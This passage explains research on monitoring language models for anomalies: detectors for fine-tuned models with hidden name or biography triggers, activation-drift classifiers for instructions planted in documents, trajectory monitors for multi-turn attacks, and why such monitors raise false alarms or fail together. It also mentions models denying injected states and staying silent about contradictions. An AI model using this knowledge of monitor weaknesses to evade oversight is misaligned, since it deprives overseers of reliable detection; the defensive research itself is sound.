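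Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried this with Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned the models to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, which included Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name from another group, which included Bob. For example, a model might add correctly for Alice and incorrectly for Bob. The test had three steps:

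1. Record the model's activations on the easiest quarter of the questions, using only names from Alice's group. These are the trusted cases.
2. Fit a detector to those activations. In the stricter version of the test, the detector sees nothing else.
3. Score cases from the hardest quarter of the questions, using new names from both groups, and check whether the cases from Bob's group get higher scores.

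The researchers used many names because a detector could otherwise succeed just by recognising that "Alice" was missing. When they added names, detection in Mistral got worse or didn't improve on all but one task, so the earlier tests were probably too easy.

One of the simplest detectors uses Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a case is from the trusted average relative to normal variation. If one activation usually varies by about 10 and another by about 1, a change of 5 is normal for the first but large for the second. Another detector, the local outlier factor, checks whether a case has fewer close neighbours than the trusted cases around it. Other detectors estimate how much each attention head affected the answer, or count sparse-autoencoder features that were never active on trusted cases.

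These are some of the average scores across tasks, on the same scale as the earlier probes, where guessing would score 0.5.

| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance of activations | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Local outlier factor of activations | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Local outlier factor of the heads' effects | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Count of new autoencoder features | Not reported | 0.74 |
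| Probe trained to recognise misconceptions | 0.64 | Not reported |
| Change in the answer when the question is rephrased | 0.51 | Not reported |

The averages hide large differences between tasks. These scores are averages over the detectors:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

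On addition and multiplication, the best detectors scored 1.00 in both models. On some other tasks, Llama hadn't learned the faulty rule, so there was no anomaly to detect. It had learned the rule for populations and sentiment, but the detectors still did little better than guessing. In the normal population cases, the correct answer was "true" for the easy questions and "false" for the hard ones, so even normal test cases differed from the trusted ones. A detector could react to that difference, which is new but harmless.

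*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) instead tests whether trusted cases can account for an output. The method makes many small random changes to the model's weights. After each change, it measures how improbable the original output is under the changed model, and does the same for the trusted cases. If the new case relies on the same internal mechanisms as the trusted ones, these values should rise and fall together, so the method flags the case when the correlation is weak.

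Keenan and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B to give a hostile reply whenever the user's biography indicated a software engineer. Mahalanobis distance scored 0.55 on this task, and the new method scored 0.98. When the trigger was a fixed marker in the prompt, all the methods scored above 0.94 once the model had learned it well. The older detectors therefore had trouble mainly when the model had to infer the trigger from context. However, the researchers planted these anomalies in small models, and real ones may be less distinct. The new method also needs much more computation, so they suggest using it to check cases flagged by a monitor that needs less.

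A monitor can also check for harm directly instead of novelty. *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* found that probes could identify harmful prompts from a model's activations with up to 99% accuracy, even when the model went on to comply. Such a probe might catch a harmful request whose ordinary wording gets it past a surprisal filter. But researchers have to train the probe on examples of harm, so it may miss kinds they didn't include, whereas the main reason to monitor for novelty is to detect unforeseen problems.

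### Drift from the user's task

A monitor can compare a model with its own earlier state instead of with trusted cases. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues used this approach in *Get my drift?* (2024) to detect instructions hidden in documents. They recorded the model's activations after it read the user's request and again after it also read an outside document, then subtracted the first from the second. They trained a simple classifier on these differences to distinguish clean documents from ones with an inserted instruction.

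In six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, the classifier scored at least 0.99 at the best layers. The test included malicious instructions and jailbreaks that were not in the classifier's training data. On a harder private collection of about 13,000 cases, it scored 0.93 for one of the models without retraining.

The classifier detected instructions, not just questions in unexpected places. Abdelnabi and colleagues compared documents containing an instruction to answer a question with documents that mentioned the same question in passing, as in "you may be wondering". The classifier scored only about 0.6 in early layers but about 0.99 in later ones. In the taxi example, a monitor like this might flag the instruction to approve the bill but not the note about pence.

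However, drift doesn't show that an attack has worked. A second version of the monitor measured the distance between the two states, and it was about the same whether or not the model carried out the inserted instruction. Like an agent that notices evidence without using it, the model could register an instruction and not act on it.

Harmless text can cause drift too. When Mixtral 8x7B summarised real chat logs, which are full of users' requests, the average distance was 1.15, compared with 0.55 for clean documents and 1.57 for attacks. The average for chat logs fell to 0.54 when the prompt strongly emphasised ignoring requests in the logs. The signal therefore depends partly on how the model interprets the text, though the researchers say they don't know exactly what the activations capture.

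### Movement over a conversation

Some attacks spread a request over many messages, each of which looks harmless. *A Low-Latency Fraud Detection Layer for Detecting Adversarial Interaction Patterns* (2026) found that detectors reading one turn at a time scored at most 0.26 on F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct (a perfect score is 1). The dataset spread the evidence across turns by design, so the result doesn't show how common such attacks are. To detect gradual attacks, *NeuroFilter* (2026) tracks "activation velocity", the change in a model's activations from one turn to the next.

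Kulkarni (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Detection*, tracks the whole path. If v_t is the activation vector at the end of the user's turn t, the monitor computes five measures:

- Drift, which is the distance from v_(t−1) to v_t.
- Cosine similarity between v_(t−1) and v_t.
- Path length, which is the sum of all the drifts so far.
- Acceleration, which is the latest drift minus the one before.
- Mean drift per turn.

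If the first three drifts are 2, 6 and 5, the path length is 13, the mean drift is about 4.3 and the acceleration is −1. A conversation can end close to where it started and still have a long path. Kulkarni proposes that an attacker first builds trust, then steers the conversation and finally makes the harmful request, and that each change of phase moves the model's activations.

The monitor gives the activations and the five measures to a classifier, which flags a conversation if it estimates a probability of attack above 50% at any turn. On 797 synthetic conversations it had not seen, a classifier using only activations detected 76.2% of attacks on Gemma 3 27B. Adding the five measures raised this to 93.8%, with false alarms on 3.5% of harmless conversations. Kulkarni also trained a separate monitor for each of four models from different families, with 24 to 70 billion parameters. These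 monitors detected 89% to 96% of synthetic attacks. Classifiers that used only the five measures and were trained on one model worked poorly on the others.

The monitor did much worse on real conversations. When Kulkarni trained it only on synthetic data, it raised false alarms on 99.1% of harmless real chats in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Kulkarni then added real chats and staged attacks from SafeDialBench to the training data. On a test that mixed all three sources, the best monitor, for Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 89.4% of attacks with 2.4% false alarms. On the real chats alone, the detection rate was 47% to 71%. A breakdown by model gives 52% to 58%, with false alarms on 5% to 7% of harmless chats. An automatic moderation filter labeled which real messages were attacks, so some labels may be wrong.

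The mixed result may also be too favourable. SafeDialBench contains only attacks, and the monitors detected at least 99.5% of them after training on other conversations from the same source, but none without that training. So the monitors may have learned, at least partly, to recognise the dataset's style.

The case that attacks cause more movement is also weaker than it appears, because every turn lengthens the path, and a long, harmless conversation can look like an attack. A threshold on path length, which requires no training, detected 99% to 100% of attacks but also flagged 29% to 62% of harmless conversations.

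*PsychoPass* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) shows how much conversation length can affect a classifier's score. The study represented 7,525 simulated attacks as paths, using the text of the messages instead of a model's activations, and trained classifiers to distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. The classifiers scored 0.991. Successful attacks took 3.3 turns on average, while failed ones usually ran to the limit of eight. Removing the number of turns from the inputs made almost no difference, because path length supplied the same information. When the comparison used only the first six turns of longer conversations, the score fell to between 0.65 and 0.70.

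This doesn't directly test Kulkarni's monitor, which distinguishes attacks from harmless conversations. Kulkarni also removed the turn number from the inputs, and detection improved slightly. But the monitor still used path length, which partly reflects the number of turns. Ozmen and Majumdar recommend reporting results with and without equalising length, which would show how much of a monitor's success comes from the shape of the path.

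### The model's own statements

The monitor that uses the least compute searches a model's answers and reasoning for signs that the model found something wrong. Its alarms are also the easiest to interpret, because a statement like "the lookup service seems to be down" gives a likely cause, which a Mahalanobis distance doesn't.

*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) found that three models didn't always agree on whether the same failure was anomalous. It sorted their descriptions by whether they called the failure unusual, treated it as normal or did both. The models were less likely to call it anomalous when they reported on it in a batch or after a delay. All three called it anomalous when told that a failure had just occurred, but by then the prompt had already pointed it out.

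A model's silence about problems is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Models can deny injected states that are detectable in their activations, and agents often don't mention contradictions in their tool results. A report can also be wrong, as when a model mistakes a real situation for a test. A model's statements are therefore most useful alongside other signals.

### How many alarms are real

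Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 conversations are attacks, and a monitor detects 90% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless conversations. It would flag 9 of the 10 attacks and about 100 of the 9,990 harmless conversations, so about 8% of its roughly 109 alarms would be real.

If p is the share of conversations that are attacks, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

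share of alarms that are real = d·p / [d·p + f·(1 − p)]

This is Bayes' rule again. An alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by d/f, which is 90 here, but the odds started at only 1 to 999. The same calculation gives these results for the monitors Kulkarni tested, still assuming 10 attacks in 10,000 conversations:

| Monitor | Attacks detected | Harmless conversations flagged | Total alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
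|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 90% | 1% | 109 | 8% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, mixed test | 89.4% | 2.4% | 249 | 4% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, real chats | 55.3% | 5.4% | 545 | 1% |
| Path length alone, best case | 99% | 29% | 2,907 | 0.3% |

Whether 8% is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. A person spending five minutes on each conversation could review 109 in about nine hours, but 2,907 would take more than 240 hours. An alarm that automatically stopped the conversation would interrupt 100 harmless users to stop nine attackers.

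A second monitor can help a lot if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose it also catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, and it checks the 109 flagged conversations. If its errors are independent of the first monitor's, it will flag about eight attacks and one harmless conversation, so almost 90% of the remaining alarms will be real. If it makes the same errors, it will flag all 109 again.

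### One signal for many anomalies

If models handle different kinds of surprise with the same internal mechanisms, a single monitor might cover them all. Suppose developers want to detect broken tools, false data, planted instructions and tampering with activations. Four separate monitors, each with a false-alarm rate of 1%, would together flag about 3.9% of harmless conversations if their errors were independent. A single monitor could keep the rate at 1%, and might also detect anomalies nobody had anticipated.

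So far, there is little evidence for a signal that broad. The gates that many injected concepts suppress are a candidate, but nobody has shown that a broken tool suppresses them too. The detectors that Johnston and colleagues tested worked well on arithmetic but failed on sentiment. Kulkarni's monitors failed on attacks from a source that wasn't in their training data.

Overseers would also learn little about the cause from a shared signal. In the taxi example, the same alarm might mean a corrupted download, a new accounting rule or fraud. Some methods retain more detail. Keenan and colleagues trained one model with two hidden triggers, and their method separated the two kinds of anomaly from each other and from normal cases. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* describes a monitor that records how signs of harm develop from layer to layer, including where they first appear. That gives a reviewer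 more information than a single score, though it doesn't identify who or what caused the problem.

The most serious risk is that several monitors could fail together. If three monitors each miss 20% of attacks and their errors are independent, all three will miss only 0.8%. If they all depend on the same signal, they may miss the same 20%. Johnston and colleagues found signs of this problem. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's scores correlated at 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with the count of new autoencoder features. They correlated at only 0.60 with the scores of a detector based on the heads' effects, so that detector provided more independent information, although simply combining the two kinds of input didn't improve the results. Optimising a system against a signal can also weaken that signal for every monitor that relies on it.

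A shared signal is therefore better for choosing which cases to examine than for deciding what to do about them. The second check should use a different source of evidence. If an alarm goes off while the postcode agent is working, a separate program could look up an address that worked earlier. This takes one query, doesn't depend on the model's activations, and can show whether the service has broken.
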